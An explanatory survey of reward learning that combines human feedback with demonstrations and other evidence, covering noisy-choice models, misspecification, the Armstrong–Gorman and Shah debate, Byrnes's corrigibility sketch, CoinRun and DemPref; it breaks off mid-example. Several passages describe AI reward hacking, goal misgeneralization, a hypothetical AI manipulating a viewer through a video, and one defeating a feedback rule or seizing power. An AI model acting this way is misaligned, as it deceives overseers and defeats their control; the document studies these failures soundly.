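# Combining human feedback with other ways of learning human values

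## Human feedback, other evidence about values, and why each needs the other

Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a system learns what people want from evidence about them, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. It is named after the reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour by how much a person wants them. A reward function for a cleaning robot might add ten points for a clean floor and subtract fifty for a broken vase. In reinforcement learning, a system uses such a rule to practise by trial and error, keeping whatever raises its score.

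A reward function for chess is easy to write because only winning counts, but most tasks are harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to define either task in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt will often produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wants. Researchers are therefore interested in learning the reward function from people.

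### Two kinds of evidence

Human feedback consists of the judgements people give about an AI's behaviour or in answer to its questions. People give feedback when they tell a recipe app that last night's curry was too hot, pick the better of two draft emails, or correct an email an AI assistant wrote.

Non-feedback evidence is any evidence about a person's values other than judgements of the AI, such as demonstrations, past choices, written text, and the state people have left the world in. The diner's old shopping receipts are an example. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point to shoes lined up by a front door, which somebody must have bothered to arrange, and to a spotless carpet beside a paved path, which suggests that the household walks around the carpet. People "leak" such information all the time, whether or not they mean to teach anyone.

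Many researchers use the word feedback more broadly. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) count demonstrations as one of six types of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. The narrower sense is more useful for asking how one kind of evidence can check the other, because evidence such as receipts and carpets exists before the AI has done anything for people to judge.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the main technique for learning from behaviour, infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is presumably pursuing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a reward function and looking for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the central difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. An extreme example, from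 The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is the function that gives zero to everything, which fits any behaviour because it makes every behaviour optimal. Watching for longer does not solve the problem, because the reward stays ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that the ambiguity can be resolved for one class of problems, but this requires observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with different weights on the future.

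*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard three-step method for training a language model on human comparisons, as used for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts the score a person would give. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The training also penalized the model for drifting too far from the version that had imitated the contractors.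 The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

That recipe already combines the two kinds of evidence, since training on text and example answers comes before any comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; edition from September 2026) describes the recipe as one component of training among several. Developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and other AI systems supply many of the judgements that people used to give.

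### A formula for imperfect choices

To learn anything from a choice, a system needs a human model: an assumption that links what a person wants to what the person does or says. The usual one is that people are noisily rational. They tend to choose what they want more, and sometimes slip. In symbols,

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Dividing by the sum over all the options turns these quantities into probabilities. With two options only the gap between their rewards matters, and the chance of picking the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)). Take a gap of 1. At β = 0 the person is flipping a coin. At β = 1 the better option wins 73% of the time, and at β = 3 it wins 95% of the time. A gap of 3 at β = 1 also gives 95%, so a comparison alone cannot separate a careful person with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong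 preference.

Real people are noisy enough to need something like this. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which matches the 73% above only by coincidence. If every pair had one truly better answer and the contractors erred independently, each would have picked the better answer about 84% of the time. The plain formula predicts almost no mistakes when the gap is wide, but people still make them, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

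The formula is so useful because it can handle far more than comparisons, as Jeon and colleagues showed. A demonstration is a choice among all the things the person could have done. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. Even the clean carpet is a choice of one state of the house over others. So a system can use one calculation for both kinds of evidence, provided it can specify what the alternatives were.

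Suppose a travel assistant does not know whether its user prefers quiet or a central location. It holds a belief over rewards, meaning a probability for each reward function the user might have, and it starts at 50/50. A hotel on a side street scores one point more than a hotel on the main square under the "quiet" reward, and one point less under the "central" reward. The assistant offers both, and the user picks the side street. At β = 1, a user who wanted quiet would make that choice 73% of the time, and a user who wanted a central location would make it 27% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "quiet" rises from 50% to (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 73%. A second answer of the same kind would raise it to 88%. At β = 3, the first answer alone would raise it to 95%.

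### When the person was judging something else

Now suppose the user picked the side-street hotel because its photograph showed a swimming pool. Neither of the assistant's two rewards accounts for pools, so its calculation is the same as before. Even if the user would much rather be central, other things being equal, the assistant is 73% sure of the opposite, or 95% sure if it takes the user to be reliable. Asking again with the same photographs would make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

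Misspecification, a mismatch between the real person and the assumed human model or the set of rewards considered, affects other evidence about values as badly as it affects feedback. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that this person likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations, some such mistakes were harmless on average, but in the worst cases the robot's inference moved strongly toward the opposite of the true reward.

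No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters how fast errors in the inferred reward grow with errors in the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that even an arbitrarily small difference between a person's behaviour and the model can lead to a wildly wrong reward. However, the proof places the differences at exactly the actions the system happens to observe, which would be very unlikely in practice. The paper also proves that, under a smoothness condition that many natural biases satisfy, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Small model errors then cause only small reward errors on average, but a large model error, such as overlooking the pool, could still cause a large one. *Human irrationality* (2021) ran simulations in which the person had a systematic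 bias, such as short-sightedness. Treating that person as noisily rational did far more harm than the bias itself did when the system knew about it.

Real raters may judge something other than what they are supposed to. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by secretly instructing language models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone, then asking crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Compared with these checks, the crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the tone was assertive. Factual errors also lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. The researchers concede that their own judgement is not strictly unbiased, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. The team that runs a French government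 site for comparing chatbots similarly cautions in *compar:IA* (2026) that voters may favour longer and more confident answers when the information is about equally good.

A reward model can then make matters worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used set of training comparisons. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These figures alone are weak evidence of bias, since the answers with lists may simply be better. So the researchers built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and had both people and models choose between them. Across five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The reward models mostly matched people on lists but differed from them more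 than half the time on jargon, which the training data favored only slightly.

Training against such a model can lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores highly on a reward function without giving people what they wanted. Christiano and colleagues saw an early case in the video game Pong, where a program stood in for the human raters and chose whichever clip earned more points. When the researchers collected all of its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

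### What each source lacks on its own

A demonstration can reveal more about a person's values than a comparison. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person walks around a rug to reach a goal. This path rules out reward functions in which the rug is good, the goal is bad, or a dirty rug is desirable. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal reveals nothing about whether the goal is good.

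But demonstrations are also flawed, and they never cover every case. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that has watched its owner merge in front of several ordinary drivers. When it meets an aggressive driver, it merges the same way and crashes. Some robot arms have so many joints that hardly anyone can steer them well enough to demonstrate what they want. Even a faithful demonstration can teach the wrong behavior, since there is evidence that people want their self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they themselves drive.

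Comparisons avoid most of these troubles, because a person can recognise good driving without being able to drive well. But each answer to a two-way comparison carries very little information, at most one bit. That is enough to halve the possibilities, so picking out one reward from a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten perfect answers. Imperfect answers carry less information. The hotel answer above carries about 0.16 bits at β = 1 and 0.72 bits at β = 3.

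How much a system learns from a comparison also depends on which options it compares. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car estimating how fast its owner wants it to merge, starting with every speed from 20 to 30 mph equally likely. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would seem to split that range in half. But the two speeds have nearly the same reward whatever the owner wants, so the owner can't tell them apart, the answer is random, and the car's estimate doesn't change.

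Demonstrations and comparisons are worth combining because they have different weaknesses. Demonstrations can quickly narrow a huge range of possible rewards, and comparisons can then resolve remaining ambiguities or correct errors. Bıyık's team built a robot that uses them in this order.

### What an asker has to decide

An AI that asks people questions needs some prior knowledge to decide when to ask, what to ask and how to interpret the answers.

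Asking takes the user's time and patience, so it makes sense only when the answer could change something the user cares about. The travel assistant should check before it pays for a non-refundable room, but it should probably not check about the pillows. To tell these cases apart, it must already have some idea of what the user would mind.

Which question the system should ask also depends on what it already believes. A common method uses its current beliefs about rewards to compute which question should reduce uncertainty the most. Christiano and colleagues used a crude version, training several reward models and showing people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. A deeper limit is that an assistant whose candidate rewards all leave out pools has no uncertainty about pools to reduce, so it will never ask about them.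 Because good questions depend on existing beliefs, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman proposed in 2021 that the AI learn about values first so that it can ask better questions afterwards.

Interpreting the answer takes the most knowledge, because it depends on how reliable the person is, which options they noticed, and what they were judging. Someone who knows that raters overlook errors in confident prose will give less weight to a vote for the confident answer. Likewise, if an assistant knew from past bookings that this user nearly always stays somewhere with a pool, it would learn much less about whether the user wants quiet from their choice of the hotel on the side street. It could then ask again, offering two hotels that both have pools.

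## The 2021 proposal for an AI that learns values first and then asks better questions

Armstrong and Gorman's proposal came out of an online argument in late 2021. They thought a safe AI would need to know a great deal about human values, while other researchers thought it would need to know much less, as long as it asked questions. Armstrong and Gorman later published together from a company called Aligned AI.

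Armstrong was particularly worried about morally underdefined situations, in which people's existing values give no clear answer, or give different answers depending on how the question is phrased. One example he gave was the start of the American Civil War. The Constitution seemed to forbid secession, but nobody had settled whether a president could actively stop it. Abraham Lincoln claimed war powers to do so, while his predecessor had concluded that the federal government couldn't. A powerful AI could raise stranger questions, such as whether it should copy people's minds into computers if the copies would have slightly different personalities. Armstrong called extending human values to such cases "value extrapolation", and he had argued that fully understanding it was necessary and almost sufficient for a safe AI.

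### An assistant that asks

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that any safe AI would know something about human values. He said GPT-3 already knew a lot about them, possibly more than he did. But he saw no reason to build in all of them, including strange philosophical cases, when an AI could act like a well-motivated personal assistant.

Armstrong had put a hard case to the other side. An AI realises that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs gets deployed, and both designs would put the world in an unprecedented situation. Shah's assistant would describe the two possibilities, explain truthfully what each would lead to, and ask the person which one they want. If it could predict that the answer would depend on the order of its questions, it would ask how the person would like to be asked. If that didn't help, it could pick at random or take an average. If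 there was no time to ask, it would make its best guess.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, compared this to a scaled-up version of informed consent. They called it potentially powerful but explained why they thought it would not be enough.

### Six centimetres and a cat

The 2021 proposal begins with a superintelligent AI that wants to harm people but has to follow a rule to seek feedback. The AI would use all its ingenuity to defeat the rule's purpose, and unless the rule were perfectly defined, it would only slow the AI down. An AI with no ill will, whose sole aim was to comply with the rule, would be no safer, because it might fill the universe with imitation humans who give it feedback forever. So the rule protects people only if the AI already cares about its purpose.

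Shah could accept all of this, since he had assumed a well-motivated AI from the start. The more serious part of the reply is that such an AI would still have to understand how people think, so that it could translate their answers into values, and would have to know when to ask. For example, "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is normally a pointless question for a robot to ask its owner, but it is vital if there is a cat between the robot and the wall. The movement is the same in both cases, and the robot can tell them apart only if it knows that people mind much more about crushing a cat than crushing a cushion.

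Deciding when to go up a level is just as hard. Armstrong and Gorman considered a rule that depends only on the AI's abilities, under which the AI asks people how they want to be asked whenever it could get them to give any answer it likes. But an AI might have that power from the beginning, and it would then ask about phrasing before every six-centimetre move. People want it to do this only for things that are important to them, so the rule must also depend on what those things are.

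An AI that already knew what people would want on reflection could do all this easily, but Armstrong and Gorman doubted that any other AI could. They also argued that if an AI relying on feedback caused a catastrophe, an investigator could probably trace the failure to an answer that the AI had misinterpreted, or to a question that was itself manipulative or dangerous.

### The suggestion

The AI therefore needs to know people's values in order to ask about them properly. Near the end of the post, Armstrong and Gorman suggest bootstrapping as a way around this problem. Other methods of value learning might give the AI a rough knowledge of human values and make it well-motivated when it asks for feedback. The answers would then add to that knowledge, which could improve the AI's value learning and extrapolation, and in turn its use of feedback, and so on.

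The suggestion takes up only a few sentences. Armstrong and Gorman gave no algorithm and did not say which other methods they had in mind or how much an AI should learn before its first question. They called it an area worth investigating.

A household robot shows how the loop might work. It learns from books and films that people love their pets, so when the cat is in the way, it stops and asks what to do. The owner tells it to wait, and adds that the cat panics if anything comes near her while she is eating. The robot now knows something it could not have learned from books, and next time it will ask about mealtimes as well. But suppose the robot had learned from its books that a cat is a kind of furniture. It would see no reason to ask, so the owner would never have a chance to correct it, and the error would remain after any number of conversations about other things. The risk is circularity,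 in which the values being checked also determine what the AI asks or how it interprets the answer, so the check misses their errors.

Another problem is that a system could learn from text exactly what people want and still pursue something else. The 2021 proposal does not explain how the other methods would motivate the system to act on people's values as well as teach it what they are. In a later post, *Value generalisation 2* (2026), Armstrong warns that an AI's ability to work out our values is no use to us if its own goals are different.

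### Alice, Bob and the alien

Shah doubted that good questions require so much prior knowledge. In a comment under the post, he pointed out that Alice could ask sensible questions while helping Bob, even without knowing what Bob would want on reflection. This doesn't seem to depend on both being human, since Shah thought Alice could help an alien too. She would make mistakes, but presumably not catastrophic ones, unless the alien had very peculiar values, such as believing that a certain spoken word makes the universe as bad as it can be.

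Armstrong replied that Alice could not help an alien sufficiently unlike humans. She would need a theory of mind for it, meaning an understanding of how its behaviour and statements relate to what it wants. Without one, she would only be projecting human assumptions onto it. Shah agreed that Alice should learn the theory of mind first and be very conservative until she had, but he would be surprised if a very intelligent Alice couldn't learn it.

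By this point the two sides had moved closer. The post had already granted that an AI doesn't need to know all of human values, only enough to work out the rest when necessary. Shah had now accepted that some learning must come before the asking. They still disagreed about how hard that initial learning is.

Armstrong made his case in a follow-up post, *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, by reversing the example. An alien named Alice comes to Earth to learn what humans want. She notices that people say different things depending on whether they are in public or private, and whether they are emotional or calm. Among her own species, public and emotional statements are the sincere ones, so she assumes the same of humans. She finds plenty of support for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private. Since people also obey the powerful, she concludes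 that the praise is sincere.

A human who wants to correct her will probably take her aside and explain the mistake calmly. She gives this no weight because it is private and calm. If humans work out why and start correcting her publicly and with feeling, their corrections will seem forced. She will then rightly conclude that emotional speeches composed for her benefit are also insincere, which makes her theory more accurate in one detail but harder to correct overall.

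This is a plain case of circularity, since the human model that needs correcting also interprets the correction. But the story is weaker as an argument that the problem is likely to arise. One commenter was surprised by the alien's confidence, and expected a careful observer in her position to be too uncertain to act. Another suggested testing her theory on a matter of fact that people have a motive to lie about, to see whether their public or private statements are more often true. Someone else denied that calm private speech is closer to people's real values, which shows that humans don't fully agree on how to read one another.

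Another commenter said that any AI needs some labelled examples of good and bad to start with, and that these would presumably settle which statements to trust. Armstrong accepts that labelled information could fill the gap, but it would have to reach the AI as something more than another human statement. If the alien has to decide whether the labels are sincere, she still faces the problem of which human statements to trust.

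### Why behaviour does not reveal values on its own

Armstrong also had a mathematical reason for pessimism. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagined an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, and therefore has nothing left to learn by watching. This complete description of the person's behaviour is the policy, π. Two hidden things produce it. One is the person's reward function, R. The other is a planner, p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits the person if

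p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to find R, but every possible reward function fits, because a planner that ignores the reward can always produce π. Unlike the ambiguity Ng and Russell described, this one may remain no matter how many environments the observer watches the person in, because the observer doesn't know how well the person is choosing in any of them.

The natural remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, but some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. For a traveller who always books the quiet hotel, one of the simplest explanations by this measure is that the traveller wants nothing and books it anyway. Another is that the traveller's only wish is to do, at every moment, exactly what the traveller does. A third is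 that the traveller wishes only to avoid those actions and fails every time. A program for any of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour. No explanation that fits the behaviour can be much shorter, because it must contain everything needed to compute that behaviour.

A sensible explanation is probably longer. In one experiment on bias, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A good account of someone with this bias has to give the exact size of the effect and explain why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that sensible explanations are longer, and state this as a conjecture, because anyone who could define "sensible" precisely would probably have solved the problem already.

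A separate result does not depend on this conjecture. If we reverse the reward function in the correct explanation and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. This assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, but they would have to know that explanation beforehand.

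### What this implies for the loop

Answering a question is a behaviour, so the theorem applies to human feedback as much as to demonstrations or past choices. In the noisy-choice formula from the previous section, for example, β and the reward appear only as a product. Someone who likes quiet hotels and tends to choose what they like (β = 1) will therefore give the same answers as someone who dislikes them and tends to choose what they dislike (β = −1).

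If the travel assistant considers these two kinds of chooser equally likely, the probability of "quiet" stays at 50% when the user picks the side-street hotel, even after a thousand such choices. If the assistant is instead 90% sure that its user tends to choose what they like, the first choice raises that probability to 68%, and further choices bring it closer to 90% but never past it. The last 10% is doubt about the human model, which more questions of this type can't remove.

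The loop therefore has to start with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. According to Armstrong, a brain scan could not supply them either, because someone would still have to say which parts of the brain count as the person's wants and which as their errors.

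Despite the theorem, the loop may still work if it starts with reasonable assumptions. For example, the assistant learns quickly if it assumes that users tend to choose what they like, which nobody seriously doubts. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is no reason for despair, and hope that a few minimal assumptions plus enough data will be sufficient. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Nobody knows whether an AI would need a few obvious assumptions or many subtle ones. If it needs only a few, Shah is right that the first stage of learning is manageable.

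Human writing may be a good source of these assumptions, because it is full of people's judgements about what other people want. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* gives an example with GPT-3. When a user asked whether shouting insults at people showed a wish to help them, the model replied that it was more often a sign of anger or frustration. When asked whether the insults could ever be meant as help, it suggested that they might be intended to make people aware of something they had done wrong. Most readers would interpret the behaviour in the same way. Two sensible answers about a familiar situation can't show that the assumptions would be right in an unfamiliar one, but they do suggest that an AI trained on human text is more like Alice helping Bob than like the alien.

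### Byrnes's alternative

Steven Byrnes, who also took part in the 2021 exchange, wanted the AI only to recognise what people in general find acceptable and stay well within those limits, rather than work out everything a particular person wants. For example, it might consider a plan only if the plan bore less than a 1% resemblance to each of several descriptions, such as "I'm causing destruction" and "the supervisor wouldn't like this". If no plan passed, it would do nothing, so people would be responsible for not putting it in charge of anything, such as an electric grid, where doing nothing is dangerous.

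Armstrong and Gorman objected that a plan can look acceptable but work by unacceptable means. For example, an AI might make an ordinary explanatory video whose colour scheme happens to hypnotise one specific viewer, and a person checking the video would see nothing wrong. Byrnes answered that this was a problem for an AI that learns to get good grades from people. His AI would instead learn the concept of being "norm-following and helpful" from material such as YouTube videos, and then compare its own plans with that concept. The comparison would take place inside the AI, so it would cover all the AI's information about the plan, including the purpose of the colours.

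This deals with the hypnotic video, but everything then depends on the learned concept. One participant in the discussion warned that an AI searching for plans that pass a list of tests will tend to find plans that break rules nobody thought to list. Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) develops the idea for an AI that makes paperclips but lets people switch it off. The AI scores each plan on how well it matches "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", and chooses one that does well on both. The second concept covers what happens along the way, so the AI could not satisfy it by taking power now and handing it back later. A critic replied that the sketch was too abstract to assess until someone defined "the humans will remain in control" mathematically, at least for a toy world.

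Byrnes agreed that it was a hard and open question what the AI should do in strange situations where its concepts break down. It might detect that the associations making up a concept now conflict, and then either give the plan a lower score or ask a person. If it asks, it is using what it learned from evidence other than feedback to decide when it needs feedback, much as Armstrong and Gorman had suggested. But Byrnes's AI only has to recognise that its concepts are breaking down, which should be easier than knowing what people would say.

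### Forming several goals and asking which was meant

Armstrong's later work is about this same breakdown of concepts. His remedy, which he calls concept extrapolation, is to safely extend the concepts an AI learned in training to new environments. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he explained that an AI's model of the world changes as it becomes more capable, and its goals have to change along with the model. If the goals remain defined in terms of the old model, the results could be terrible.

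Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a version of this on a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past lava and monsters to reach a coin. Earlier, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often missed it and carried on to the end of the level, because nothing in training had distinguished "get the coin" from "get to the right-hand end".

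Armstrong's team trained an agent in the same way, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places. It received no reward there and recorded only the first 50 steps of each level. An algorithm called ACE compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The agent could then show a person two pictures, each of a situation that one candidate scored highly, and the person would pick the one showing the intended goal. The agent trained further with the chosen reward function, and the researchers then tested it on 50,000 new levels.

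| Agent | What it pursued | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Always moved right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | The right-hand end, as it turned out | 59.13% |
| Cautious ACE agent, no human answer | The average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human answer | The candidate the person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent hardly beat a program that just kept moving right. Forming two candidate goals and pursuing both added 6.3 percentage points with no human help, and the person's answer added another 6.3. A single bit of information could help that much because the algorithm had already narrowed the question down to two goals. According to the paper's abstract, the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment, but this is strictly true only of the cautious version, since a person who picks the right goal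 is providing information about the reward.

The experiment supports the first half of the 2021 suggestion, that learning beforehand can make a question far more useful. It doesn't test the second half, because the agent asked only one question and didn't use the answer to form better candidates for another. The person could choose only between the two goals offered, so if both had been wrong, the agent would have been no better off than the travel assistant that had never considered swimming pools. The most important part is therefore how ACE finds good candidates, which outsiders can't examine because the algorithm is proprietary. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the scores don't separate the levels where it died on the way to the coin from those where it went after the wrong thing.

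This particular game also has an easier solution. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But this solution requires developers to know in advance which two goals the AI might confuse, while concept extrapolation is meant for cases that nobody foresaw.

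Armstrong returned to the loop in the 2026 post, arguing that an AI somewhat worse than people at extending values to new situations could still use the skill it has to phrase its questions well, keep people informed enough to answer them, and ask only when the answers would be most useful. It would have a practical reason to keep people in control, because their judgement would be better than its own. That reason would disappear once the AI caught up, so Armstrong wants developers to include human control among the values it starts from. This was still a plan when Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, said the work would need grants or investment, a small research team and a modest amount of computing power.

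## A robot that watches demonstrations before it asks questions

Two years before Armstrong and Gorman suggested their loop, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, an algorithm for a similar one. A person first steers a robot through a task, which gives the robot a rough estimate of what the person wants. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better. In 2020, Bıyık and colleagues added a better way to choose the questions and a rule for when to stop asking, and proved that the demonstrations should come first.

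The preferences involved are modest, such as how far a robot arm should stay from a box. But everything is explicit, so we can follow the loop step by step and find the point where it can go wrong.

### The steps

DemPref assumes that a person's reward function is a weighted sum of features that a designer has listed in advance. In one task, a robot arm called Fetch has to reach a goal. The features are the hand's average distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from a box. If Φ(ξ) lists the feature values of a path ξ, and ω lists how much the person cares about each feature, then

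R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

The robot knows the features, so it only has to learn the weights ω. It starts with all the allowed weights equally likely and then goes through these steps:

1. The person demonstrates the task one or more times. The robot gives more probability to weights under which the demonstrated paths score highly.
2. The robot looks for the question with the largest information gain minus cost. Information gain is the expected fall in its uncertainty about the weights, in bits. The cost stands for the person's time and effort, on the same scale.
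3. If even the best question costs more than it gains, the robot stops.
4. Otherwise, it shows the two paths and the person picks the better one.
5. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule and goes back to step 2.

Active querying means choosing questions by how useful their answers are expected to be. Planning a whole series of questions would take far too much computation, so DemPref picks whichever question looks best at the moment.

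In step 1, the robot treats the person as noisily rational. After one demonstration, its belief is

b(ω) ∝ exp(β_D × ω · Φ(ξ))

where β_D sets how far it trusts demonstrations. Each further demonstration multiplies the belief by another factor of the same kind. The designers choose β_D, and nothing that the person later says changes it.

DemPref's formula leaves out a step from the full calculation, which would divide by a weight-dependent sum over all the paths the person could have taken. Every path keeps some distance from the box, so without that step, unless someone adjusts the features first, any demonstration will count as evidence that the person likes distance, even one that passes closer to the box than most.

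### Questions that people can answer

The information gain of a question can also be written as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the part that would remain if the robot knew the weights

The second term measures how unpredictable the person is. This is why the hotel answer carried only 0.16 bits at β = 1. The travel assistant had 1 bit of uncertainty about which hotel its user would pick, but 0.84 bits of that would have remained even if it had known what the user wanted. The best questions are therefore ones whose answers the robot can't predict but the person finds obvious.

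The original DemPref used an older rule, volume removal, which has no such second term. After each answer, this rule multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the chance of getting that answer if that reward were correct. It chooses questions that reduce the total of these probabilities as much as possible, without rescaling them first.

Suppose the two options are the same video. Whatever the person wants, each option has a 50% chance of being picked, so any answer halves the probability of every candidate. This removes half of the total probability, the most that a question with two options can remove on average. But once the robot rescales its belief, nothing has changed, so the question scores zero under information gain. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that this useless question is always among the top choices under volume removal.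 They concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because the computer search tended to get stuck on other questions before finding the supposedly best one.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on people. Fifteen people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and 12 answered questions about the physical Fetch arm. Each person got 15 questions from each rule in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in the simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

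A question is easy here when the robot's model of the person predicts a confident answer, which happens when the two paths differ a lot on features the robot knows about. If the person is judging the paths by other features, the question may be hard, or the answer may be easy but mean something different. Bıyık and colleagues cite later research showing that easy questions may also lead people to think the robot hasn't understood what it has already learned.

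### The theorem about order

The theorem compares two robots that receive the same demonstrations and ask the same number of questions. One sees the demonstrations before asking its questions, and the other sees them afterward. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that the first robot learns at least as much on average, because the demonstrations provide the same information whenever the robot sees them, and seeing them first helps it choose better questions.

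If the robot asks only one question after the demonstrations, it picks the one with the largest information gain under its new belief. It could also have picked the question that the other robot asked, so its choice is at least as informative under that belief. The proof then applies the same inequality to a whole series of questions, where it no longer follows, because each robot chooses one question at a time and the best question now can leave it with worse ones later.

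A small example shows that the inequality can fail. Suppose there are four equally likely rewards, A, B, C and D, so the robot needs 2 bits of information to identify the right one. It can ask two questions, and the person always answers correctly. If it asks first, it can halve the possibilities with each question and identify the reward, gaining both bits.

Suppose the robot first sees a demonstration that raises the probability of A to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The best next question is "Is it A?", which gives 1 bit, while separating two of the candidates from the other two gives 0.92 bits. Half the time, the answer is yes and the robot knows the reward. Otherwise, three equally likely rewards remain, and one more question can't always tell them apart. On average, a third of a bit of uncertainty remains, so the robot has learned 1.67 bits from a demonstration and two questions,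 less than it could have learned from the questions alone.

The theorem is therefore false as stated when the robot chooses its questions one at a time. It would hold for a robot that planned the whole series of questions perfectly, since that robot could always ask the same questions it would have asked without the demonstration.

Bıyık and colleagues say shortly after the theorem that information gain comes with no guarantee about how close such a series of questions is to the best series. They had claimed such a guarantee in 2019. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) explains that the guarantee applies when someone fixes all the questions before hearing any answers, but not when each question depends on the answers so far.

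The advice may still be good in practice. In simulations of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 questions, Bıyık and colleagues found that starting with the demonstration was consistently a little better than adding it afterwards. Having a demonstration mattered much more than its timing, especially when the robot had asked only a few questions.

### When a wrong belief stops the questions

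The theorem is about averages, and it assumes that the robot gives demonstrations exactly as much weight as their reliability warrants. A misleading demonstration can do more damage than a badly chosen question.

Suppose the Fetch robot is considering four equally likely rewards. The person may want the arm high or low over the table, and either close to the box or wide of it. The robot can ask two questions, "high or low?" and "close or wide?", and each would give it 1 bit of information. For simplicity, assume again that the person always answers correctly.

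The person demonstrates a path that stays rather high. This gives no information about the box, but it raises the probability of the two "high" rewards to 0.4 each and lowers that of the two "low" rewards to 0.1 each. The question "high or low?" would now provide 0.72 bits of information on average, while "close or wide?" would still provide 1 bit. The first question should be worth less, since the demonstration has already provided part of the answer.

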